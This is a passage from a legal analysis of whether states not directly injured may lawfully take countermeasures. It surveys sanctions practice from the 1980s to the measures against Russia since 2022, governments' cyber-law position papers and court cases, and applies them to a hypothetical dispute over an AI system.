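In two of the Commission's episodes, governments did give a legal reason, but they cited a fundamental change of circumstances rather than a right to take countermeasures. The Netherlands had promised Suriname financial aid in a treaty with no clause on suspension. It stopped paying after the military government's crackdown in December 1982 and said that the human rights violations were such a change. Members of the European Community made the same argument in 1991 when they suspended their cooperation agreement with Yugoslavia, which required six months' notice.

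Fundamental change of circumstances lets a state suspend or leave a treaty if the conditions on which both sides had relied have changed drastically and unforeseeably. The test is strict, and the ICJ held in the Danube case that Hungary had not met it. A countermeasure leaves the treaty in force, so it seems to suit a government that wants to put pressure on another and then resume the relationship.

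The two episodes count somewhat against C. The facts were much like those of the other cases, yet governments that wanted a legal argument did not use the one C needs. They may have thought the treaty argument safer, without believing that countermeasures were unlawful. Either way, a lawyer who lists these episodes as third-state countermeasures is replacing the reason the governments gave.

### Measures after 2001 and by non-Western states

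The Commission's list is almost entirely Western, and Dawidowicz argues that it left out a good deal. He lists measures by Tanzania against South Africa, Nigeria, Burundi and Zimbabwe. When African states imposed sanctions on Burundi in 1996, Botswana told the Security Council that they deserved commendation. Yet Tanzania and Botswana both criticized countermeasures in 2000. The Burundi sanctions fall within the period the Commission surveyed, so their absence from the list supports his argument, though some of the African measures may have been retorsion.

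Syria is Dawidowicz's main example. In 2011 the European Union, the United States, Switzerland, Turkey, Japan, Australia and Canada imposed sanctions over the government's violent repression. The Arab League imposed its own and suspended Syria's membership. In September 2012, sixty states in a working group on sanctions called on all others to freeze the assets of senior officials and of Syria's central bank. They described their measures as "effective, proportional and coordinated". Proportionality is a condition for countermeasures but not for retorsion, so they may have had the law of countermeasures in mind, though politicians also use the word more loosely.

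The coalition was large and varied, which weakens Brownlie's complaint that only a few mainly Western states take such measures. But not all sixty states necessarily breached international law. Some may have had no Syrian assets to freeze, and most officials have no special protection for their private bank accounts. The freezes on the central bank and on President Assad are the most likely breaches, because international law gives states and their serving leaders certain immunities. Lawyers disagree about whether those immunities protect assets from a government's order or only from a court's. The European Union's 2002 freeze on the assets of Zimbabwe's president, Robert Mugabe, is a similar case.

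The Arab League's suspension of Syria is harder to use as a precedent. Dawidowicz considers it unlawful on its face, which would mean it needed an excuse. However, the League acted as an organisation towards one of its own members, and the Articles on State Responsibility do not cover acts of international organisations. The suspension is better evidence of how seriously Arab governments took the breach than of what any one of them could lawfully do to Syria alone.

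In May 2021 Belarus diverted a Ryanair flight to Minsk and arrested a dissident journalist on board. The United States then suspended its 2019 air services agreement with Belarus, according to Airline Weekly's *Fallout From Belarus Hijacking Continues as U.S. Moves to Suspend Air Rights*. The airline was Irish, so the United States had a weaker claim to be injured than several European states did. The episode supports C if the agreement did not permit an immediate suspension. Willie Walsh, head of the airlines' trade association, objected that "two wrongs do not make a right". The law of countermeasures is an exception to that principle, but no US official is reported to have relied on it.

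### Measures that may have needed no excuse

This practice is easy to overcount because the same sanction can breach an obligation to one state and not to another. In 1981 Poland belonged to GATT but the Soviet Union did not, so American limits on exports to the Soviet Union broke no GATT rule. Governments also announce sanctions in packages, which can include measures that breach no obligation. The 1986 Act banned South African coal and steel, but it also stopped federal agencies from promoting tourism to South Africa, which the United States had presumably never promised to do. It would therefore be wrong to count the Act as a single countermeasure, or to count every measure in it as a separate one.

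Many trade measures may also have been lawful under GATT itself, which lets a member take action that it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in time of war or "other emergency in international relations". The 1986 Act declared that the situation in South Africa was "an emergency in international relations" and that action was necessary to protect "the essential security interests of the United States". Congress seems to have copied the treaty's language to protect its import bans from challenge. If the exception applies, the measure does not breach the treaty and need not be justified as a countermeasure. The exception gave governments an argument within the treaty, though it is doubtful that a distant government's treatment of its own citizens threatens another state's security.

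An order from the Security Council can also make a sanction lawful, since UN members must carry out its decisions even if another treaty says otherwise. The wording and date of the resolution matter. In 1985 the Council only recommended measures against South Africa, and landing rights were not among them. When the EU imposed its flight ban on Yugoslavia in 1998, the Council had ordered an arms embargo and mentioned possible further measures, but had not ordered a flight ban. The EU's regulation said the ban was meant to make Yugoslavia comply with the Council's resolution, but that aim did not itself authorize the ban.

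The Iraqi and Libyan cases are hard to use as evidence of custom because the United States acted only briefly without Security Council authorization. It froze Iraqi assets on the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, and the Council ordered all states to impose sanctions four days later. In February 2011 it froze the Libyan government's assets one day before the Council ordered a narrower freeze on Muammar Gaddafi and his family. Other states had little reason to object to measures that the Council was about to require, so it would be rash to base a rule of custom on those few days.

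The best remaining examples are the suspensions of landing rights in 1981, 1986 and 1998, and Argentina's textile and meat agreements. The freezes on central bank assets may belong with them. The group is small but fits C's case fairly well, because C also wants to suspend an air agreement.

The breaches in these episodes are less like A's. In each episode, the acting states objected to something the target's government had done itself, such as invading a neighbour or persecuting its own people, and not to a failure to control a private company. C would be the first state to use this practice against a state whose wrong was carelessness, unless A's refusal to act was so deliberate that it amounted to taking part in the company's conduct.

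### Practice without legal reasons

Dawidowicz accepts that the evidence is unclear. Governments usually explain why they are imposing sanctions but rarely say what makes them lawful, and Crawford noted that they seemed to prefer other concepts to countermeasures. Dawidowicz argues that governments did rely on the underlying idea, since they pointed to a grave breach by the target, and that no justification other than third-state countermeasures was available.

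That reasoning assumes that the governments thought they were acting lawfully, and some plainly had doubts. The German official expected a lawsuit, and British officials first said that the treaty forbade what Britain then did. Unless a state explains its conduct, observers cannot tell whether it is exercising a right or breaking a treaty for a good cause and accepting the risk. In other cases, governments relied on a different justification, as the Dutch did when they argued that circumstances had changed and Western states did when they invoked GATT's security exception.

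Even so, unexplained practice has some value. It shows that uninjured states have repeatedly set aside treaty rights in response to grave breaches, so the category is not purely an invention of lawyers. It also shows how other states reacted. Yugoslavia protested in its own case, and Russia objected to the sanctions on Syria, but Dawidowicz finds that such measures have caused surprisingly little controversy. This helps C slightly, though many of the silent states had nothing at stake.

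States' usual inaction over atrocities abroad also does little to weaken C. C is a claim about what states may do, and a state can leave a permission unused without denying that it exists. Frequent inaction would matter only if governments explained it by saying that the law prohibited them from acting, as Britain did for about a week in 1998.

The missing reasons matter most for the second element of custom, the belief that the conduct is lawful. It is disputed whether a court may infer that belief from conduct alone, and the inference is weakest where the record contains contrary statements. Anyone who relies on the Yugoslav flight ban therefore has to consider Britain's explanation for its conduct as well as the conduct itself.

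## State practice against Russia since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 led to far larger sanctions than any of the earlier episodes. The first two links in C's chain are hardly in doubt here. The UN General Assembly deplored the invasion as aggression, with 141 states in favour, and in 1970 the ICJ had given the ban on aggression as an example of a duty owed to all states. The open questions are whether the states that imposed sanctions broke obligations to Russia, and whether they thought the law allowed it.

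Far fewer states imposed sanctions than condemned the invasion. Russia's complaint about the aviation sanctions named 37 states: the 27 members of the European Union, the United States, Canada, Britain and seven smaller European countries. A few others, such as Japan, joined the financial measures. Lim and Mitchell (2023), in *Neutral Rights and Collective Countermeasures for Erga Omnes Violations*, observe that developing and non-Western states largely did not join the sanctions, though many condemned Russia's military action.

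A state may stay out of the sanctions because it wants to keep buying Russian oil, not because it thinks they are unlawful. Lim and Mitchell argue that the law does not rule out collective countermeasures against Russia, and that every other state is free not to join them. As evidence of custom, though, the coalition against Russia was in one way less representative than the one against Syria, which included Turkey and the Arab League.

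### The frozen reserves

Central banks keep part of their reserves abroad, in foreign currency and bonds. After the invasion, Western governments barred Russia from using about $300 billion of its state assets (Firestone, *Belgium's 'Golden Goose' Is Keeping Billions From Ukraine*, 2026). Most of the money is at Euroclear, a Belgian clearing house that holds securities for banks and governments. Euroclear had about €204 billion of it at the end of September 2026 (ABC News, *EU proposes fresh $49 billion loan for Ukraine as war costs mount*, 2026). Russia still owns the assets but cannot sell or withdraw them.

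International law gives a state's property immunity from measures of constraint, such as seizure to satisfy a court judgment. As with Syria's central bank, lawyers disagree about whether that immunity also covers a freeze ordered by a government or parliament without a court. Tom Ruys argues that immunity restrains only courts, so a government's freeze does not breach it. Menno Kamminga finds it "incongruous" that a central bank could invoke immunity against judges but not against ministers. Philipp Janig also concludes that immunity covers these freezes, but he relies on states' own legal views about sanctions against state property, which makes his argument better evidence of custom.

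There are also intermediate positions. Some scholars think immunity applies to governments and parliaments only when their acts are judicial in nature. Ingrid Brunk thinks a government may freeze a central bank's assets without breaching immunity but may not confiscate them, since confiscation generally involves the courts. The ICJ may resolve part of this in Iran's case against Canada, because Iran complains of legislative and executive measures against its property as well as judicial ones.

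C can use the freeze as an example of a third state setting immunity aside only if the freeze breached immunity and so needed an excuse, as Kamminga and Janig think and Ruys and Brunk dispute. Daniel Franchini thinks that central bank sanctions probably violate several other rules too, including some in economic treaties, so C may be able to rely on a breach of those instead. C would still have to show that the governments believed they had a right to act. Kamminga thinks the freeze can be excused as a third-state countermeasure, but acknowledges that the Group of Seven (G7), which coordinated it, did not describe it that way.

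The freeze fits the conditions for countermeasures fairly well, whatever name the states imposing it used, because they can return the assets if Russia ends the war and makes reparation. Its length is a possible difficulty, though a countermeasure may last until the wrongdoer complies, and Russia has not complied. *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, describes the assets as frozen indefinitely and reports that Russia's central bank has challenged an EU regulation that stops it from recovering €200 billion from Euroclear.

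### The airspace bans

The airspace bans are closer to what C has in mind. Within days of the invasion, the EU, Britain, Canada and the United States closed their airspace to Russian aircraft, and Russia closed its airspace to most of theirs. Western governments also cut off supplies of aircraft parts.

The 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation (the Chicago Convention) recognises each state's sovereignty over its airspace. Article 9 lets a state close that airspace temporarily in an emergency, but the closure must apply equally to the aircraft of all other states. A ban on Russian aircraft alone does not meet that condition. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokeswoman Maria Zakharova's answer to a media question* (2025) accordingly calls the measures "unilateral, discriminatory" and a violation of the Convention.

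The sanctioning states have at least two answers that do not rely on countermeasures. The first is that under Article 6 of the Convention, scheduled airlines need permission to enter another state's airspace, which states usually grant in separate bilateral agreements. Russia may therefore have a weaker claim under the Convention for Aeroflot's daily services than for its charter flights and private jets, which Article 5 generally allows in without prior permission. The second is Article 89, which preserves the freedom of action of states affected by a war, whether they are belligerents or neutrals. It is unclear how strongly a war must affect a state before it can rely on this article, but Poland, which borders Ukraine, would have a stronger case than Canada.

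Russia made its complaint in October 2023 to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* reproduces the procedure. Under Article 84, the Council decides disputes about the Convention that the parties cannot settle by negotiation, and Council members may not vote on disputes to which they are parties. The losing side can appeal to the ICJ or to an arbitral tribunal. A state that fails to comply with these provisions loses its vote in the organisation.

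The voting rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization's Council may prevent any decision. A decision requires 19 votes, a majority of all 36 members, including those not entitled to vote. Respondents cannot vote, so each one with a seat on the Council makes that majority harder to reach. The Council can still decide a politically charged case, as it did over Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which was shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014. According to the American Society of International Law, Australia and the Netherlands brought that case in March 2022, the Council decided it in June 2025, and Russia appealed to the ICJ in September 2025.

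In November 2025 Russia's complaint about the sanctions was still at the stage of preliminary objections, which are arguments that the ICAO Council should not hear a case. The Council of the EU's *EU:n toimien koordinointi ICAOn neuvoston 236. istuntoa varten* (2025), a note coordinating member states' positions, recommended deferring any substantial discussion to the next session. The respondents had therefore not yet had to explain on the merits why the bans were lawful.

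If Russia's complaint goes further, some of the respondents may have to defend their measures as countermeasures. In 2020 the ICJ held that the ICAO Council could hear Qatar's complaints against neighbours that had closed their airspace to its aircraft, even though those neighbours defended the closures as countermeasures. Such a defence would therefore not by itself prevent the Council from hearing Russia's case. But the respondents could win on Article 89 of the Chicago Convention without addressing the rights of third states.

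Russia has had no more success in ICAO's assembly, where all member states sit. In a working paper, the Russian Federation (2025) complained of "unilateral coercive measures" by some of the Convention's parties. According to ch-aviation, an airline industry news service, Russia failed to win support for easing the sanctions and did not regain its seat on the Council. This shows how isolated Russia was, but it is weak evidence that other states consider the bans lawful, because a delegation can refuse to help Russia without taking a position on what an uninjured state may do.

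### The withdrawal of trade privileges

Members of the World Trade Organization must normally give each other most-favoured-nation treatment, which means charging a member's goods no higher tariff than the same goods from anywhere else. In spring 2022 the United States, Canada, the EU, Japan and others withdrew this treatment from Russia. Canada, for example, put a tariff of 35 percent on almost all Russian goods. Unless an exception applies, withdrawing the treatment would breach GATT.

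Western states relied on GATT's security exception against Russia, as they had against Argentina in 1982. In a joint statement in March 2022, a group of WTO members including the United States and the EU echoed the exception's wording and said the actions they might take included suspending most-favoured-nation treatment.

The argument was stronger than in 1982, partly because of a case Russia had won. Ukraine had complained to the World Trade Organization about Russian limits on goods crossing Russia by road and rail. In 2019 a panel held that it could decide for itself whether there was a war or other emergency in international relations, but that the state imposing the limits could judge, in good faith, what its essential security interests were and which measures it needed. The panel found that such an emergency had existed between Russia and Ukraine since 2014, and it accepted Russia's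 defence. Russia could hardly deny that the emergency existed after February 2022.

A distant country still has to connect the war to its own security, but the panel required less explanation when an emergency is close to armed conflict. Withdrawing Russia's trade privileges was therefore probably lawful under GATT itself. If so, it did not have to be justified as a countermeasure and adds almost nothing to the evidence for third-state countermeasures, although it probably affected more trade than all the import bans of the 1980s combined.

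### The case for confiscation

As the war went on, some governments and lawyers wanted to give Russia's frozen reserves to Ukraine. Firestone argues that the only legal way to take them is a "transfer" that pays down the reparations Russia owes. A legal opinion supplied to the EU defended third-state countermeasures as lawful and called the opposing view "rigid".

The argument for confiscating Russian state property starts from Russia's unmet duty to compensate Ukraine. Under Article 48, an uninjured state may demand reparation on Ukraine's behalf, and Article 54 refers to lawful measures to secure it. Confiscation would breach Russia's immunity, but on this view the breach would be excused as a countermeasure. Kamminga accepts that excuse, although he describes the purpose as inducing Russia to halt its aggression. He also cites a Canadian statute that allows Canada to confiscate a foreign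 state's property in response to a grave breach of international law, but a national law does not establish an international right.

The main objection is that confiscation cannot be undone. A state that cannot recover its money by complying has less reason to comply. Supporters can reply that the ordinary conditions for countermeasures require reversibility only as far as possible, and that Russia would lose nothing if each euro taken reduced its debt to Ukraine. This reply is stronger on fairness than on law, because offsetting the debt would turn the countermeasure into a way of collecting it, and the states doing the collecting would also decide how much Russia owed.

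Critics also argue that confiscation would be disproportionate and that its wider effects could harm fundamental human rights. The proportionality objection is the less convincing of these two, because Russia is expected to owe hundreds of billions of euros in reparations. The objection about reversibility is the strongest overall, because it would apply even if every state accepted third-state countermeasures in principle.

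### Profits and loans instead

In 2024 governments settled for using the income from the assets. When bonds owned by Russia mature, Russia cannot withdraw the proceeds, so cash builds up at Euroclear and earns interest. In May 2024 the Council of the EU announced that the resulting profits would go to Ukraine's military support and reconstruction. In June the G7 agreed to lend Ukraine about $50 billion, to be repaid from future profits, and in October the EU set up a fund to help Ukraine repay the loan. ABC News reported in November 2026 that Euroclear had so far paid the EU about €8 billion.

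The loan arrangement needed to be excused as a countermeasure only if the profits belong to Russia. Firestone argues that the cash generated by the sanctions does not belong to Russia, while Philippa Webb considers the question open. If Firestone is right, the EU has taken nothing from Russia, and the loan is not an example of a countermeasure. The EU said that the arrangement was consistent with its contractual obligations and the applicable law, and did not mention countermeasures.

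In 2025 the European Commission tried to use the assets themselves without confiscating them. Euroclear would have lent the accumulated cash to the EU, which would have lent it to Ukraine, and Ukraine would have repaid it only after receiving reparations. Russia would have kept its claim against Euroclear. This partly met the objection about reversibility, but Russia could not have had its money back until somebody repaid the loan. Belgium blocked the plan, and in December 2025 EU leaders instead agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion interest-free.

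That loan proved too small, and by late August 2026 the assets were "back on the table", according to Euronews' *Once again, the EU grapples with thorny questions on Russian assets* (2026). Two weeks later the Commission played down the idea, as the title of Euronews' *Russian assets not the focus now, Brussels says as calls grow louder* (2026) indicates. On 18 November the Commission proposed to borrow another €45 billion on the markets and use the interest on the Russian assets to help pay for it.

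EU leaders failed to agree on the new loan at a summit that ended on 27 November. Eyal (2026) explains in *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* that 24 of the 27 members could approve the loan, but its financial guarantee needed all 27, and the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia refused. Germany had also said it would agree to the EU's next long-term budget only if every member took part. The leaders planned to return to the loan in mid-December. At the start of December, the reserves were still frozen and nobody had confiscated them.

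### Why governments have not confiscated the reserves

Brunk reads this restraint as evidence that the customary rules on immunity and countermeasures do not permit confiscation, because in her view governments very much want to confiscate the reserves and those rules have stopped them. Events in 2026 give her argument some support, because the EU kept looking for money elsewhere even when its members could not agree to lend it. Legal advice also played a part, as a legal team reportedly told the Commission that confiscation would be unlawful, particularly under domestic laws.

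Governments also have strong financial and political reasons not to confiscate Russia's frozen assets. Belgium, which hosts Euroclear, could face Russian claims if the assets were gone. Other governments worried that foreign investors would take their money out of Europe. Russia could also retaliate against Western companies. In May 2024 a Russian court ordered the seizure of about €795 million in assets belonging to Deutsche Bank, Commerzbank and UniCredit, in lawsuits over Western sanctions. China, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia reportedly feared the precedent that confiscation would set for foreign assets held in Europe.

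In November 2026, Katarína Mathernová, the EU's ambassador to Ukraine, gave a political reason for the delay. She told a conference in Kyiv that adding Russia's frozen assets to the budget talks "would make the discussion impossible" (Shandra, 2026, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*). A government that thought international law forbade confiscation could easily have said so. However, her remark was about the timing of negotiations, so it does not rule out legal doubts.

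Financial and political caution explains the restraint better than a shared belief that the law forbids confiscation. The United States and Britain had pressed the EU to go further, which suggests that not all the governments involved thought they were legally barred. The advice to the Commission also matters less for customary international law because it relied largely on domestic law.

Even if Brunk is right about confiscation, her argument does not apply to C's air treaty. The same governments that would not take the reserves have frozen them for almost five years. If they had thought that third states could not take any countermeasures, and that the freeze needed an excuse, they should have doubted the freeze too. Their conduct fits a legal distinction between holding property and taking it, as well as a financial one. Suspending landing rights is much more like holding property than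 taking it, because C can restore the flights.

### What the Russian case adds to earlier practice

More states have taken part in the measures against Russia than in the earlier suspensions of landing rights, the sums are far larger, and states have been willing to maintain the measures for years despite retaliation. Russia is also a nuclear power with a permanent seat on the Security Council, which weakens any suggestion that states take such measures only against small or isolated countries. Other states acted without an order from the Council partly because Russia could veto one.

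This practice has the same limit as the measures against Argentina and Iraq. Ukraine was plainly an injured state and had been asking for sanctions, so the practice supports a right to act at a victim's request better than a right to act alone. This makes a request from B more valuable to C. The United States has also claimed that the invasion injured it, in which case its measures would not be third-state countermeasures, the category whose legality is disputed.

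C would still find it harder to establish the breach. The states that sanctioned Russia could point to a public invasion that 141 governments had voted to deplore. A dispute over what A's officials knew about an AI system, and whether they could have stopped it, is unlikely to produce a similar vote before C has to decide about the flights.

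## What governments have said the law is

Governments have broken treaties in response to aggression and atrocities, but they have seldom said that the law entitled them to. C therefore needs direct evidence of *opinio juris*, that is, government statements on whether third states may take countermeasures. There are more of these statements now than in 2001, mainly because governments have been debating how to respond to hostile cyber operations.

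By June 2025, 33 states had published a paper or speech on how international law applies in cyberspace. Delerue's *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace* found that 11 of them addressed countermeasures by states that are not injured. Jackson and Paddeu's *The Countermeasures of Others* collected statements that governments made elsewhere, such as in the Sixth Committee. The International Law Commission regards an express public statement that a practice is lawful as the clearest sign of *opinio juris*, so these texts deserve more weight than most of what governments say when they announce sanctions.

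The last column of the table shows whether a statement covers countermeasures in general or only those that answer cyber operations.

| State | Date and occasion | View on countermeasures by states that are not injured | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Support** | | | |
| Estonia | 2019 speech, 2021 UN paper | They may support the victim; countermeasures can be "individual or collective" | Cyber |
| Poland | December 2022, cyber paper | Custom now allows them "in pursuit of general interest" | General |
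| Italy | 2022, comments on peremptory norms | Allowed | General |
| Ireland | July 2023, cyber paper | Allowed "in limited circumstances" | General |
| Costa Rica | July 2023, cyber paper | Allowed if the duty was owed to all, or if the injured state asks | General |
| Austria | April 2024, cyber paper | Allowed if the duty was owed to all, "especially" if the injured state asks | General |
| Netherlands | April 2024, response to its legal advisers | Allowed after serious breaches | General |
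| Colombia | February 2025, cyber paper | Allowed if the duty was owed to all | Cyber |
| **Rejection** | | | |
| France | 2019 and 2021 cyber papers, later statement | "Not authorised" | Cyber at first, later general |
| Canada | April 2022, cyber paper | Too little practice and *opinio juris* so far | Cyber |
| **Reserve** | | | |
| New Zealand | December 2020, cyber paper | "Open to the proposition" that a victim may ask for help | Cyber |
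| United Kingdom | May 2022, speech | States may consider how the law could accommodate calls for help | Cyber |
| Denmark | July 2023, cyber paper | Not fully settled | General |
| China | 2007 and 2016, Sixth Committee | Wanted Article 54 left out of any future treaty; has noted disagreement among states | General |
| Russia | 2019, Sixth Committee | Doubtful or unsettled | General |
| Algeria | 2022, Sixth Committee | Doubtful or unsettled | General |

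China's position is hard to classify. Jackson and Paddeu count it among the states that reject the right, and its proposal to drop Article 54 supports that reading, since the remaining articles would then mention only injured states. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, also lists China, along with Russia, Iran and Brazil, as a state that still objects. But a state can say that there is disagreement about a right without denying that the right exists.

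Several governments have published or updated their views since Delerue's survey. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* describes 2025 papers from Thailand, South Korea and New Zealand. It reports a view on countermeasures only from South Korea, which defends them as a way to protect the injured state. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* reports that Belgium published a position in 2025, Slovenia published one in 2026, and Estonia plans to revise its own. It lists points of agreement among NATO members, including the rule that countermeasures must aim at compliance, but none of them concerns third states.

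### Two different rights

The statements are harder to compare than the table suggests, because governments have two different rights in mind and often confuse them. C might be entitled to act because A owed the duty to every state, including C. Or C might be entitled to act because B asked for help, even if A owed the duty only to B. The general debate about Article 54 concerns the first right. Delerue points out that the cyber debate is mostly about the second, because governments worry that a small state under attack may lack the skills to respond and because international law already lets states defend one another against armed attack.

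Estonia started the cyber debate in 2019, when President Kersti Kaljulaid said her country was "furthering the position" that other states could support the victim of a cyber operation. She did not mention duties owed to all states, and "furthering" suggests that Estonia was proposing new law. New Zealand and Britain spoke of requests from victims. Shortly before stating its refusal, Canada also discussed helping an injured state that asks for help. France's 2019 paper ruled out responses to "an infringement of another State's rights", which sounds like a breach of a duty owed only to that state.

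Delerue records no position from France or Canada on breaches of duties owed to all, while Jackson and Paddeu count both as opponents of collective countermeasures. Delerue's reading is closer to the wording of the two governments' papers. But the Chatham House paper reports that France has since said it does not recognise collective countermeasures, without distinguishing between kinds of breach. The paper also reports that France has refused to describe EU sanctions as countermeasures. France is therefore an opponent, while Canada's position is uncertain.

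Sorting the statements this way helps C. Seven states say that a third state may respond to a breach of at least some duties owed to all: Poland, Italy, Ireland, Costa Rica, Austria, the Netherlands and Colombia. France clearly disagrees and China probably does. A right that depends only on B's request has much less support, with Costa Rica accepting it and Estonia and Ireland seeming to.

Costa Rica's paper is the most useful to C. From April to June 2022, ransomware attacks by two criminal groups based in Russia severely disrupted Costa Rica's public agencies, including the fund that runs its health service. Medical staff could not open patients' records, and the government sought technical help from Microsoft, the United States, Israel and Spain. A year later, Costa Rica told the United Nations that states may respond collectively "to cyber or non-cyber operations" with "cyber or non-cyber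 countermeasures". On that view, C could stop A's flights in response to an attack on B's hospital networks if the attack involved a breach by A, and either A owed the duty to all states or B had asked for help.

Most of the other supporters are more cautious. Poland and Ireland were thinking particularly of breaches of peremptory norms, and Poland gave aggression as an example. The Netherlands requires a serious breach. Colombia would allow countermeasures against "the State responsible for the cyber operation", a phrase that fits a government that carries out an attack better than one that fails to stop a private company. Austria's paper, in the text published by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, says that cyber activities "would rarely breach" a duty owed to all. It says a campaign inciting genocide, for example, might breach one if the campaign is attributable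 to a state, but that proportionality would significantly limit the response even then.

A could therefore accept almost everything these governments have said and still deny that C may act. If A merely supervised a company badly, C would have trouble showing that the Polish, Irish, Dutch or Austrian statements cover the case. C would have a stronger case if A knew that patients were dying and refused to act.

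### Changes since 2000

Some governments have moved towards C's position. The Netherlands called the draft of 2000 innovative and still had doubts in 2022. Poland had noted "important opposition" to countermeasures by third states, and Austria had called their use to enforce duties owed to all "a thorny problem". All three now say the law allows them. Italy and Costa Rica had already accepted the draft in 2000, so their later statements clarify their support more than they add to it. France moved the other way. It had proposed improvements to the draft but now rejects such countermeasures.

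None of the seven governments that wanted the draft deleted or neutralised is among the supporters in the table. Britain has come closest to joining them, but its 2022 speech only invited states to consider what the law "accommodates, or could accommodate". C can therefore show that the right has gained supporters, but not that its main opponents have accepted it. This seriously weakens C's case, because a customary rule does not form while a significant number of states object.

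Most of the supporters are European, and no African or Asian government appears among them. Support from Colombia and Costa Rica matters more than their size suggests because, as Jackson and Paddeu note, Latin American governments have a strong tradition of opposing this kind of intervention.

Of the 33 states in Delerue's survey, 22 did not comment on countermeasures by states that are not injured. Six of those, including Cuba, Iran and Pakistan, did not mention countermeasures at all, and neither did the African Union's common position of January 2024. A government that leaves a topic out of a general paper on cyberspace has not thereby accepted other states' views on it, particularly when no one has taken a measure affecting that government.

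### The European Union

The European Union has come close to claiming that third states have a right to take countermeasures. Its diplomatic service concluded in a research paper that they do, and that the EU's sanctions against Russia qualify. The Council of the EU then added a recital, or statement of reasons, to its decision renewing the sanctions. The Council did not use the word "countermeasures", but the Chatham House paper finds some acceptance of the argument in the recital's wording and in the recital's link to the research paper.

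Some European courts have gone further. In a case brought by the Russian broadcaster RT France, the EU's judges described the measures against it as a response to aggression and to a violation of obligations *erga omnes*. An Italian regional court held that the EU's sanctions have "the legal nature of real countermeasures". Decisions of national courts can be evidence of *opinio juris*, but a regional court's ruling is weak evidence of what Italy's government thinks, and the government has in any case stated its own position.

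The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, explicitly provides for countermeasures against countries that use unlawful economic pressure on the EU or one of its members. Because that law protects the EU's own members, the EU did not have to claim a right to act on behalf of non-members. The EU has been less explicit about its sanctions on Russia, and the contrast suggests that its caution there was deliberate. France's refusal to call EU sanctions countermeasures may partly explain that caution.

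### Resolutions against unilateral coercive measures

The General Assembly has repeatedly adopted resolutions against "unilateral coercive measures", critics' term for sanctions imposed without the Security Council's authority. Much of the support comes from developing countries. A state's vote on a resolution can be evidence of *opinio juris*, so A would cite these votes to show that many governments still reject what C wants to do.

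The resolutions are evidence of broad hostility to sanctions, but they do not single out third-state countermeasures. They also cover embargoes that break no duty to the target, and a government may vote for them because it dislikes economic pressure of any kind. Governments that object to sanctions sometimes use similar measures. Malaysia reportedly does not recognise unilateral sanctions, yet it banned Israeli-flagged ships from its ports over the war in Gaza. That ban was probably retorsion under the law of the sea, though it may raise a question of discrimination.

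The votes against the resolutions do not help C much either. *Third party countermeasures making custom out of ambiguous practice* (2025), an article in the *International and Comparative Law Quarterly*, collects the explanations sanctioning governments gave. In 2021 the United States voted against a text on human rights and coercive measures because it challenged "the sovereign right of States to determine their economic relations". The United States called sanctions a legitimate means of achieving foreign policy and other objectives, and also a response to offences against international norms. This is a defence of retorsion, because a state does not need a prior breach by the other side merely to decide whom to trade with.

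The EU abstained on a 2003 resolution against economic coercion of developing countries. It explained that a state imposing sanctions should comply with international law, including its own "international contractual obligations" and World Trade Organization rules. Taken literally, this would rule out suspending an air treaty. The EU probably did not intend to renounce all countermeasures, since the literal reading would also bar those of an injured state, which set aside its obligations to the target. But one might expect a government that believed in a right to break treaties for the common good to have mentioned an exception.

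### Arguments in court

States whose sanctions have come before a court have so far defended them on grounds other than a right of third states to take countermeasures. One might expect their pleadings to show whether they think that right exists, since they had every reason to defend the sanctions.

Iran sued the United States in the ICJ over sanctions that Iran said violated the two countries' 1955 treaty of friendship. The United States relied on the treaty's exception for essential security interests. That defense is poor evidence of the US view on countermeasures by third states, because the United States had its own disputes with Iran and was not obviously acting for the international community.

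The challenge by Rosneft, a Russian state-controlled oil company, is more relevant because it concerned sanctions that the EU had imposed in response to Russia's actions against Ukraine. The EU's Court of Justice held that the sanctions were compatible with the EU's partnership agreement with Russia, which allowed measures to protect security. Because the court found no breach of the agreement, it did not need to consider countermeasures.

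In *Venezuela v Council*, the EU's courts could have explained how sanctions fit into general international law, but they treated the measures as part of the EU's autonomous foreign policy. That leaves the legal question open, though it is easier to reconcile with viewing the sanctions as retorsion than as a breach that needs an excuse.

The dispute with Qatar is closest to the argument C needs. In 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut transport links with Qatar, accusing it of supporting terrorism in breach of regional agreements. In different proceedings they relied on collective security and on the security exception in a trade agreement on intellectual property. They eventually pleaded countermeasures too, but under Article 49, which covers injured states. According to Delerue, only some of them claimed to be directly injured, so the others' measures might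 count as third-state countermeasures. But those states did not describe their measures that way.

American practice outside court follows the same pattern. In June 2023 the State Department announced "countermeasures" in response to Russia's violations of New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the two countries. The United States was plainly an injured state in that dispute. When it suspended a wider treaty on conventional forces in Europe later that year, it relied on a fundamental change of circumstances. It has also reportedly claimed to be specially affected by the invasion of Ukraine, as an ally that had "bankrolled" the country's economy and military. Jackson and Paddeu note that this claim, too, would avoid the dispute over third states.

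The United States and the four Gulf dispute states were willing to speak of countermeasures when they could present themselves as injured. Their reluctance to do so as third states is some evidence that they considered the argument risky. It does not prove that the governments thought third-state countermeasures unlawful. A good lawyer will normally argue that the client broke no rule before arguing that the breach was excused, and security exceptions are convenient because they give the state invoking them some discretion.

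### Whether belief can be inferred from practice

The states that impose most sanctions have made few express statements about the law, so the case for an existing right depends on inferring their beliefs from their conduct. Three scholars who studied the practice at length, Christian Tams, Elena Katselli Proukaki and Martin Dawidowicz, accept that express *opinio juris* is scarce but conclude that custom allows third-state countermeasures. Tams assumes that states usually believe their conduct is lawful unless something indicates otherwise. Dawidowicz adds that the practice is regular, that states have not disowned it as unlawful, and that a government with political motives can also make a legal judgment about the target's breach.

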